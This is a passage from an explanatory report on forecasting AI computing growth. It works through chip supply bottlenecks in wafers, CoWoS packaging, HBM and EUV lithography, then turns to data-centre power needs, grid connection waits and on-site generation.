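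**Superconducting computing** uses materials that carry current without resistance when very cold. Its switches are Josephson junctions, thin barriers between two superconductors. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit microprocessor with more than 20,000 junctions, each of which used about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switch. Cooling to 4.2 kelvin takes roughly 1,000 joules for every joule of heat removed, which raises the total to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. This is about 70 times less than the best present CMOS gate in Ho and colleagues' survey, but slightly more than the top of the survey's range for future CMOS. The largest obstacle is density. A chip holds far fewer junctions than transistors, and no superconducting memory has nearly enough capacity for a large AI model, so the processor would have to exchange data constantly with warm memory outside the refrigerator.

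## How to check how many chips can be made

Better efficiency can provide only part of the growth in AI computing power, so much of the rest has to come from making more chips. Each accelerator passes through several factories, and the production step with the least capacity limits how fast output can grow. A forecaster can therefore check a predicted number of chips by working out how much wafer production, memory and packaging it would require, and comparing each with what manufacturers can supply.

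### From wafer to finished accelerator

Production starts with logic wafers, which TSMC makes and then cuts into processor dies. Some dies contain defects, and the share that work is the yield. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the supply of chip components, puts yields on leading processes at 50% to 85%. Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random, then:

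yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area)

Under this rule, doubling the area of a die with a 70% yield would reduce the yield to 49%. Chipmakers rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged blocks.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM and ship it to TSMC for packaging. TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC makes many interposers on one 300-millimetre wafer, so analysts measure packaging capacity in wafers per month too. The assembled piece then goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the server's circuit board, before final testing.

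A failed package usually destroys the good dies and memory inside it. Memory is the largest part of that loss. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

TSMC typically finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before an accelerator is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. Sales figures therefore reflect factory activity from a quarter earlier.

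### A worked example

Suppose Nvidia gets 10,000 logic wafers a month for a GPU with two dies, like Rubin. The largest die that standard equipment can print measures 26 by 33 millimetres. Leaving out a 3-millimetre rim, 64 of these fit on a wafer. The example assumes that 70% of the dies work and that 90% of packages survive assembly. (Epoch AI's packaging yields are 95% to 99% for simpler designs and somewhat lower for Nvidia's newer ones.)

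good dies per year = 10,000 × 12 × 64 × 0.7 = 5.4 million

GPUs per year = (5.4 million / 2) × 0.9 = 2.4 million

Each logic wafer yields about 20 GPUs. At Rubin's 8-bit speed, a year's output would equal about 21 million H100s.

To finish 2.4 million GPUs, TSMC has to start 2.7 million packages. Each package holds two dies and eight stacks of HBM, and each stack is 11 millimetres square. With spacing, these take up about 53 by 56 millimetres, so 16 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. The table assumes 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU, as in the B300, and compares the requirements with Epoch AI's estimates of supply in 2025.

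| Component | Needed for 2.4 million GPUs | Share of 2025 supply |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic wafers | 120,000 | 9% of TSMC's output |
| CoWoS wafers | 168,000 | 26% |
| HBM | 770 million gigabytes | 27–33% by value |

The HBM share is rough because it assumes a price of $12 to $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI used for an older type of HBM. Even so, these GPUs' share of packaging and memory would be about three times their share of logic wafers, because phones and computers use most of the world's advanced logic but very little CoWoS or HBM. Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometre wafers than the four largest US designers of AI chips combined (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD).

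### Why larger packages mean fewer GPUs

Nvidia's packages have grown from one die to two, and Rubin Ultra is due to have four. The next table repeats the calculation for three package sizes, with the same yields. It assumes a four-die package has twice as many memory stacks as a two-die one.

| | 1 die, 6 stacks | 2 dies, 8 stacks | 4 dies, 16 stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size with spacing (millimetres) | 34 × 49 | 53 × 56 | 105 × 56 |
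| Finished GPUs per logic wafer | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Packages per CoWoS wafer | 28 | 16 | 6 |
| Processor dies per CoWoS wafer | 28 | 32 | 24 |
| CoWoS wafers per logic wafer | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Doubling the dies in each GPU halves the number of GPUs per logic wafer, but each GPU is twice as fast, so the computing power per wafer stays the same. A forecast that multiplies today's number of GPUs per wafer by the speed of a future four-die GPU would overstate output by a factor of two.

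Packaging gets less efficient at the largest size, because big rectangles fit badly on a round wafer. A wafer holds 16 packages with two dies each but only 6 with four, so the number of dies per wafer falls from 32 to 24. TSMC would need a third more packaging capacity for the same number of dies. A real design could do somewhat better or worse, depending on how engineers arrange the parts.

### What limits each stage

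Production of advanced logic chips is the slowest to expand. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the constraints. A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer. Until new fabs open, TSMC can only run its existing lines harder. It has already used up this option on its 3-nanometre lines, which ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at close to 100% or even above it by the end of the year, partly because the company delayed maintenance.

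A fab also needs lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns. Memory makers also use EUV machines, so they compete with TSMC for ASML's output.

HBM is made of stacked dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of phones and computers, so it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same factories. According to CNAS, a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so moving wafers to HBM reduces the total amount of memory produced. Memory makers once offset such losses by fitting more bits on each wafer, but that progress has largely stalled over the past decade.

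Packaging capacity has grown much faster because it does not depend on the most advanced lithography. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Analysts expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. The midpoints imply growth of 160% in 2024, 87% in 2025 and 43% in 2026.

Chipmakers' caution adds to the physical delays. During the pandemic chip shortage, customers over-ordered to make sure they got enough, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle factories. Repeated busts like this have reduced the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already started the AI boom. Since fabs take years to build, those decisions limit supply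 in 2026 and 2027.

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and that a mistake would be a disaster for the company. TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. Its caution is sensible because it would be left with empty fabs if demand fell, but it means high demand does not quickly lead to new fabs.

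### Which stage has been tightest

Packaging was the tightest stage from 2023 into early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity so quickly that the designers' share fell to 83% the next quarter, even though they were making more chips.

HBM became the tightest stage during 2025. The four designers used 64% to 68% of the world's supply in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Their share rose because newer chips have more memory and because US export controls largely cut off Chinese buyers from the end of 2024. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 192 for the B200, although both have the same 8-bit speed. Chinese buyers had been stockpiling before the cutoff, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated seven million stacks in December 2024. US designers could therefore increase their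 memory supply in 2025 partly by taking over China's share, which they cannot do again.

In 2026 advanced logic became scarce as well. In May, CNAS described logic and memory supply as particularly tight and packaging as easing. Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, had reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity without success. Customers had booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and had booked all the capacity of a planned fab in Arizona before construction began.

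Memory looks like the main limit on chip production in late 2026, with 3-nanometre wafers close behind. The evidence is less direct than for 2025 because Epoch AI's component estimates stop at the end of that year. But Wei said in April that TSMC's supply could meet demand in 2027, while SK Hynix expects its memory shortage to get worse.

The bottleneck also differs between companies. Packaging limited Google's plans when the rest of the industry was more worried about memory, and analysts reportedly cut their forecast for Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million.

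### The state of supply in late 2026

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had kept doubling about every nine months, despite the shortages. A possible further slowdown may only reflect sales slowing between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin by the end of its July quarter.

Shipments of Google's chips are growing faster. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, and their combined computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents. At that rate Google would receive 3.2 million TPUs a year, slightly more than analysts' reduced forecast for 2026. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's quarterly AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion, more than triple the figure a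 year earlier.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told journalists in Scotland in September that he expected the company to sell twice as many chips the following year, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year*. In August, Nvidia had formally forecast 70% revenue growth for its next fiscal year. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said revenue could double if the company had enough supply.

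The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Rubin GPUs cost more than their predecessors, so selling twice as many should more than double revenue. Huang may have been describing what Nvidia could sell with enough supply, or counting something other than GPU packages. Nvidia has previously switched between counting dies and packages, and it also sells ordinary processors and networking chips. The 70% forecast is the safer basis for an estimate, though Nvidia has an incentive to set targets it can beat.

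In June, Huang said Nvidia had doubled its capacity for the second half of 2026, but Taipei Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026) quotes him as saying capacity was "tight all over the supply chain".

SK Hynix, a leading supplier of HBM, expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. In *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*, Schoon (2026) describes SK Hynix as sold out through 2029. These reports conflict unless SK Hynix has promised the rest of its capacity to customers without long-term contracts.

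SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the worst year of the memory shortage, according to Roach's *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026). He said this on the day the company listed its shares on Nasdaq. A memory maker benefits when investors and customers expect a long shortage, so his prediction is weaker evidence than signed contracts.

Stronger evidence comes from *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026), which reports that the company is testing versions of Rubin Ultra with much less memory than planned. Customers might then need more GPUs to hold a large model. Because H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, estimates of computing power in H100-equivalents could keep growing while each unit became less useful.

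Nvidia is also paying suppliers to expand. In October it announced billion-dollar deals with six companies that make substrates and optical components or do packaging and testing (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). The extra supply is due in 2027 and 2028. Substrates and testing have received less attention than HBM, but Nvidia evidently expects them to become scarce if other stages expand.

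### More chips or better chips?

Epoch AI's sales estimates show how much of Nvidia's growth came from each source, with all its main AI chips combined:

| Nvidia's sales in the third quarter | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 221,000 | 400,000 | 1,066,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 74,000 | 343,000 | 832,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

From 2022 to 2023, computing power rose 4.6-fold. The number of chips rose 1.8-fold, and computing power per chip rose 2.6-fold because the H100 replaced the A100. The next year, Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips, but their average speed fell slightly because many were H20s, a slower model for China. Over both years, the number of chips grew 2.2-fold a year and computing power per chip grew 1.5-fold a year.

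The result is similar for the whole industry. Epoch AI finds that the performance of new AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If the chips sold improved at the same rate, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power required 2.5 / 1.6 = 1.6 times as many chips each year. This is approximate, since buyers do not switch to each new chip immediately.

Counting chips understates how much the factories had to expand, because a B200 contains twice as many dies as an H100. The four US designers spent $7.0 billion on logic dies in 2025, 2.3 times the $3.1 billion they spent in 2024. If computing power grew 2.5-fold, computing power per dollar spent on logic dies rose only about 10%. Wafer prices changed little in Epoch AI's model, so nearly all the growth in computing power in 2025 came from additional silicon.

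Rubin could make faster chips account for a larger share of the growth in computing power again in 2027. Suppose Nvidia sells twice as many GPUs as before and half of them are Rubins, with the rest as fast as a B200. The average GPU would then be 2.25 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and total computing power would rise 4.5-fold in 8-bit but only 2.6-fold in FP16. A jump in H100-equivalents next year would therefore not prove that the supply chain had stopped limiting production, because much of the jump could come from Nvidia's decision to widen the tensor cores for shorter numbers.

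### The case that chip supply will bind before 2030

AI companies have so far obtained more components mainly by taking them from other buyers, but they are running out of buyers to take from. The four US designers already use almost all HBM, so they can get more only if memory makers expand production or convert ordinary DRAM lines. CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, so taking every remaining DRAM wafer from phones and computers would less than double AI's supply. By comparison, the computing power of chips sold doubles every nine months.

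There is more room in advanced logic, where the four designers used about 10% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. Lithography limits how fast that total can grow. A wafer has to pass through an EUV machine once or more for each of its finest layers, which gives:

wafers per year = machines × exposures per machine per year / exposures per wafer

If ASML delivers EUV lithography machines each year equal to a fifth of those already installed, the capacity to make advanced chips grows by 20% a year. Faster machines raise that rate, and processes that need more exposures per wafer lower it. TSMC cannot get around the limit by building more clean rooms, because they would still need these machines and only ASML sells them. ASML could expand, but it and the suppliers of its specialized parts would need new factories and trained staff.

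The next table shows when AI would run out of logic wafers to take from other buyers. It assumes that computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and that the supply of leading-edge wafers grows 20% a year. The 20% figure is an illustration, not an ASML forecast.

| Growth in computing power per wafer | Growth in wafers AI needs | AI uses half of supply | AI uses all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
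| 45% a year, as from the H100 to Rubin | 1.7-fold a year | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |
| 10% a year, as in 2025 | 2.3-fold a year | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |

Shortages would begin well before AI used every wafer, because some of the other wafers become ordinary processors and networking chips, which AI data centres also need. AI chips are also moving to 3 nanometres, so shortages would appear first on those production lines. On these assumptions, growth of 2.5-fold a year becomes very difficult to sustain sometime between 2028 and 2031. Computing power would still grow after that, but only as fast as wafer supply and chip improvements allow. With the figures in the first row, that would be about 1.7-fold a year (1.2 × 1.45).

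The calculation is most sensitive to computing power per wafer. The 45% estimate includes the one-off gain from Rubin's wider tensor cores, so it is probably too high for later generations. The 10% estimate comes from a single year in which Nvidia moved to a GPU with little improvement per die, so it is probably too low.

### The case that money and time will relieve it

Supply shortages can end quickly. TSMC increased its CoWoS packaging capacity almost fivefold in two years, and another part of the supply chain became the bottleneck. Fabs take longer to build, but TSMC and the memory makers have been investing more since 2025. A fab begun in 2026 would open between 2028 and 2030.

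AI companies can also afford to pay much more for components. Epoch AI estimates that an H200's parts cost about $3,480, while H100s and H200s sell for about $25,000, based on its sales data. Nvidia could pay twice as much for every part and still make a large profit on each GPU. Phone makers have far less room to raise prices, so they are likely to lose a bidding war for wafers.

Prepayment eases chipmakers' fear of overbuilding because a customer who pays for a production line in advance bears much of the loss if demand falls. Large customers have reportedly offered to fund new lines for SK Hynix, including the cost of its EUV machines (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Nvidia's deals with six suppliers and SK Hynix's long-term agreements work in a similar way. SK Hynix also has plenty of its own money to invest, with record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion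 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

High prices have ended every previous memory shortage, usually by leading chipmakers to build too many factories. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors have begun to worry about a repeat. If AI spending slowed just as the new factories opened, the industry could go from shortage to surplus within a year or two.

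Money is less effective at increasing the supply of lithography machines. A customer who pays for SK Hynix's EUV machines may only move SK Hynix ahead of another chipmaker in ASML's queue. Prepayments would increase the total number of machines only if ASML and its suppliers used them to expand, and the new machines would take more time to deliver and install.

The two cases are compatible for the next few years. Companies can do little to add fabs before 2028, so supply will probably limit growth through 2027, and memory is the most likely constraint. New memory and logic factories could then ease the shortage substantially, if AI companies keep ordering enough chips to justify them. The case for a limit around 2030 depends mainly on ASML's output, and it would be considerably weaker if ASML could raise that output by much more than 20% a year. Orders also depend on electricity, because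 a company that expects to be short of power has little reason to reserve chips it cannot run.

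## How to check how much power can be delivered

A million of Nvidia's B300 GPUs have a combined TDP of 1.4 GW, but a data centre needs more than 3 GW to run them, because other computing equipment and cooling also use power. To compare forecasts of chip production and electricity supply, a forecaster first has to convert the number of chips into the power they need at the data centre's grid connection. Estimating when that power can arrive is harder, because developers can build a data centre much faster than most utilities can connect it.

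### From the chip to the grid connection

Epoch AI does the conversion in three steps, using Nvidia's specifications for racks of B200s. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and links between chips. Switches between servers, and the computers that manage them, multiply the total by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion multiply it by another 1.4.

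site power = GPU power × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = GPU power × 2.44

The GPUs therefore account for about 40% of the power at the connection. The next table applies these factors to a million GPUs of each recent type, with Rubin at its lower power setting.

| Power for one million GPUs (GW) | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Whole servers | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| All computing equipment | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
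| Whole site | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The factors fit the B200 best because they come from B200 racks. Applying them to the B300 assumes that processors and switches draw more power whenever the GPUs do. If the other equipment instead draws the same power as in a B200 rack, a million B300s need 3.2 GW.

The factor for cooling and losses varies most between sites. This factor, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the whole site's power divided by that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's 1.4 is the average of two estimates for sites at full load, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis. For large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, Epoch AI usually assumes 1.2, which would reduce the power needed for a million B300s to 2.9 GW.

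Nvidia's planning figure for Rubin is 40,000 GPUs per 100 megawatts, or 2.5 GW for a million, compared with 4.4 GW in the table. Cooling explains part of the gap, because Nvidia assumes a PUE of 1.1, which would lower the table's figure to 3.5 GW. The rest of the gap would disappear if the average GPU drew about 1,300 watts instead of 1,800, or if the other equipment in a Rubin rack used relatively little power. Until operators publish measurements, 2.5 to 3.5 GW is a reasonable range for a million leading GPUs.

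### What 500-kilowatt racks require

Power per rack is rising faster than power per chip because GPUs are drawing more power and sitting closer together. By Epoch AI's factor, a rack of 72 B200s draws 72 × 1,200 × 1.53 watts, or 132 kilowatts (kW). The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. If the B200 rack is typical of 2025, a rack drew about 12 kW in 2020 and will draw about 530 kW in 2027. The 144 Rubin Ultra packages that Nvidia planned in 2025 to put in one rack would draw a similar amount, 518 kW, before counting any other equipment.

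Air cannot remove that much heat from a cabinet the size of a refrigerator. If the air warmed by 15 °C, a 132 kW rack would need about 7 cubic metres of it per second. A 530 kW rack would need 29, a wind of roughly 80 kilometres an hour. Water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat per litre, so 2 litres per second are enough for the 132 kW rack and 8 or 9 for the 530 kW rack. In a modern AI data centre, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

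Wiring poses a similar problem. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a given conductor rises with the square of the current. Racks of B200s distribute power internally at about 50 volts. At that voltage, a 530 kW rack would carry more than 10,000 amperes and need very thick copper bars. At 800 volts, the current would be about 16 times smaller and the same conductor would lose about 256 times less energy. Distributing direct current also avoids some conversions, because the grid supplies alternating current while chips need direct current. Much of the equipment needed for 800-volt direct current is already used in electric cars and solar farms.

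AI servers also put unusual strain on a power supply because thousands of chips start and stop work together. The IEA reports repeated swings in power draw of more than half a server's rated power within a second. Data centres worldwide may have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, which can absorb these swings.

These are mostly engineering trade-offs. If a 530 kW rack proved impractical, operators could spread the same GPUs over four racks, though this would take more floor space and slow the links between some of the chips. A shortage of electrical equipment could slow growth more. New racks need large numbers of power converters and transformers, and the IEA warns that a few producers, notably in China, supply some of the critical materials and parts.

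### How much power AI uses now

The largest operating AI data centre passed 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW) of power capacity for computing equipment in autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, at about 1,037 MW in early November. SpaceX's Colossus 2, which led in September, was second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Abilene site was third at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

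The order of the top two is uncertain. Epoch AI infers most of these figures from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. The ranking also leaves out cooling. With Epoch AI's default factors, Colossus 2 would need more power in total (1.32 GW) than New Carlisle (1.24 GW). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still describes Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity.

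The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The largest project under construction that Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That would be 2.2 times the November 2026 record after about a year and a half, which is slower than doubling every ten months. Developers could still beat it with a site they have not yet started, but they would have to build quickly.

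Epoch AI multiplied the TDP of every AI chip sold worldwide by the end of 2025 by 2.5 and got about 30 GW, the power needed to run all the chips at full power at once. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 150 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, or 17 GW on average. The two estimates are compatible because chips do not always run at full power, and many of those sold in 2025 ran for only part of the year or not at all.

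### Projections to 2030

Forecasters use different units, so the table below converts annual electricity use into average power. One GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh.

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, with use by AI-focused centres tripling, or growing about 25% a year. For the United States alone, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects 649 TWh, up from 192 TWh in 2024. It compares this with other forecasts, including a 2026 one from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), produced with Epoch AI, forecasts the power needs of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's more recent *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) projects that US AI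 data centres could need 100 GW by 2030.

| Forecast for 2030 | Covers | TWh a year | Average power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres, world | 950 | 108 |
| IEA | AI-focused data centres, world | 465 | 53 |
| Smith and colleagues | All data centres, US | 649 (521–843) | 74 (59–96) |
| EPRI | All data centres, US | 390–800 | 45–91 |
| Ostrovsky | AI data centres, US | – | 100 (power demanded) |

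The forecasts in the first and third rows are hard to reconcile. If both were right, data centres outside the United States would use only about 300 TWh in 2030, compared with about 220 TWh in 2024. In 2025 the IEA put US use in 2030 at about 430 TWh, and Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and accelerators companies will buy. The IEA projects that accelerator shipments will grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, while Nvidia formally forecasts that its revenue will grow 70% in a single year, although part of that growth comes from higher prices.

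Smith and colleagues estimate electricity use by multiplying total expected server shipments by the power each server draws. They do not model a shortage of grid power, so their estimate assumes that every server can be powered. The largest uncertainty they tested is how heavily servers are loaded when they answer users' requests. Raising these servers' average load from 20% to 30%, and their idle power from 20% to 30% of the rated maximum, increases the total to 782 TWh. This scenario needs no extra power connections, because the same servers draw more power through their existing ones.

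Data centres use about half of their grid connection capacity on average, because operators leave room for backup and maintenance. On that assumption, supplying 649 TWh a year requires 148 GW of connections, which means adding 17.4 GW each year from 2024 to 2030.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, forecasts total US electricity demand. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres would take 11.8% of NERC's total for 2030, compared with 4.7% of actual use in 2024. NERC's 2030 total is about 35% higher than demand in 2024, which requires growth of roughly 5% a year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that US electricity use will rise by close to 2% in 2026. Either growth will soon speed up sharply, or NERC's members expect more new customers than will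 appear.

Ostrovsky's forecast of 100 GW is high compared with the IEA's figures but below what the recent trend would produce. He reports that the power needs of data centres have roughly doubled every year. If AI's power needs kept doubling each year from 30 GW in late 2025, they would reach 960 GW in late 2030, more than a quarter of the world's electricity. All of these forecasts are far lower, which implies that growth in power will slow.

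### How long each step takes

Construction is no longer the slowest part of a data centre project. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in two years or less. The full report behind the IEA's projections (IEA, 2026) gives waiting times for most of what such a site needs, and Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* gives the waiting time for new power plants.

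| | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Data centre of about 1 GW | 2 years or less |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Grid connection for a new US power plant | 55 months (median) |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection for a data centre | 5–10 years in many places |

A project can wait for several of these at once, so the longest wait sets the date. A long wait does not by itself limit growth. If every data centre waited five years but utilities connected twice as many each year as the year before, power would still double annually, five years behind demand. Long waits are a problem in 2026 because few people foresaw the AI boom in 2021, so utilities and manufacturers did not start the projects that would be finishing now.

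**Grid connections.** Before connecting a large customer or power plant, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of power and which lines and substations would need upgrades. Data centres, solar farms and gas plants all compete for the same engineers' time. The median US power plant now waits about three times as long as in 2005, when the wait was less than 20 months.

Much of the queue for grid connections is speculative, since developers often apply in several places and build in one. In Texas, requests from large customers, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, while the state's record demand is 85 GW. Grid operators have begun asking for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which should shorten the wait for serious applicants even before anyone builds new lines.

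**Transformers** change the voltage of alternating current, and a large site needs several stages of them between the transmission line and the racks. The wait for them is two to three years, not much longer than construction, so a developer who orders early loses little time.

Worldwide orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and a new customer now waits about five years for one. SemiAnalysis, which tracks 40,000 generators, expects the US power industry to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, with more from 2028. Wind and solar farms are quicker to build but do not supply the steady power that AI data centres need.

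**Permits and local opposition.** The IEA cites a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Growing opposition could also lead states to end their tax breaks for data centres, which at least 37 states offered in late 2025.

Electricity bills are one of the main complaints about data centres. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and that an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. But between 2020 and 2025, states with many data centres often had smaller price increases than average. A grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales, but a full grid has to build more capacity to meet new demand.

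Local opposition can stop individual projects, but it can't stop the industry as long as other towns accept data centres. It mostly delays developers, because those who move have to apply for a new grid connection. Statewide bans would be a much bigger obstacle.

### Ways round the queue

The most popular way to avoid waiting for the grid is to build a power plant on site, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Latitude Media describes two larger campuses in Texas. One in Abilene has both a grid connection and a new gas plant, and one in Shackelford County should run entirely off-grid on up to 1.4 GW of gas generators. Among the campuses over 100 MW proposed in 2025, the largest would generate all their own power, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026).

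An off-grid site needs more generating capacity than its peak demand because turbines break down and need maintenance, and there is no grid to fall back on. The IEA calculates that on-site gas capacity has to exceed demand by 30% to 70%, so a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators, which are already in short supply. Gas turbines can also harm people living nearby. After xAI installed its turbines in Memphis, local levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply.

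Estimates of how much on-site power companies will build vary widely. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, mostly in the United States, but its satellite tracking shows that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned US projects. SemiAnalysis projects more than 40 GW of on-site power at US data centres by 2028, including piston engines and fuel cells, which do not depend on the turbine makers. In Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*, Tim Hade of Voltus, which pays electricity users to cut demand at busy times, calls that timeline a fantasy. Hade's company would profit if he is right, but the low number of construction starts supports his view.

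Hade expects data centres to get power sooner by using less of it when the grid is busiest. Utilities build enough plants and lines for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, which equals switching off completely for 22 hours a year or running at half power for 44.

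The total spare capacity is more than enough for the growth that Smith and colleagues project, about 52 GW of average power between 2024 and 2030. But it is spread across the country, while data centres cluster in a few regions. Other new customers will also want some of it, and NERC forecasts that they will add 106 GW on average. To use the spare capacity, operators have to pause training runs or move users' requests elsewhere at short notice, and utilities have to trust them to do it. Ostrovsky remarks that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Still, the lost computing time costs so little that even partial success would be worth a lot. Some grid operators now offer faster connections to customers who accept interruptions.

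Batteries make flexibility easier because a site can run on them for a few hours while it draws less from the grid. To replace a power plant for days at a time, a developer would have to combine them with a lot of solar power. Vernon designed such a system for a 100 MW data centre in Yuma, Arizona, in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable*. It has 526 MW of solar panels, and backup generators supply 1% of the electricity. A company could have a system like this running in less than two years, but only somewhere sunny with plenty of cheap land.

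A company that cannot get enough power in one place can link several sites, which matters most for training. Ostrovsky writes that the largest training runs could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW. In 2025 Epoch AI's researchers worked out how a 10 GW run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres and connected by fibre-optic cables. They expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Linking sites lets developers use pockets of spare capacity too small for a giant campus, but it does not increase the total electricity supply.

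Other countries have more power available. According to Fortune (2025), Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and reported that people there regarded energy as a "solved problem". Ma writes in her newsletter that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in a year when the United States added 51 GW. Much of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated power, but the gap is still very large. China's constraint is chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

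American companies can also build abroad with their own chips. Developers have planned almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East, several times the region's current capacity. The 2026 conflict there has made those plans riskier, since attackers have targeted data centres in war zones.

Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost constant and there is no queue for a grid connection. At 25% efficiency, solar panels for 1 GW would cover about 3 square kilometres. The satellites would also need more than a square kilometre of radiators running at room temperature, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Orbital computing could affect totals for 2030 only if companies launched several times that much hardware within four years.

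### The dispute over whether power binds

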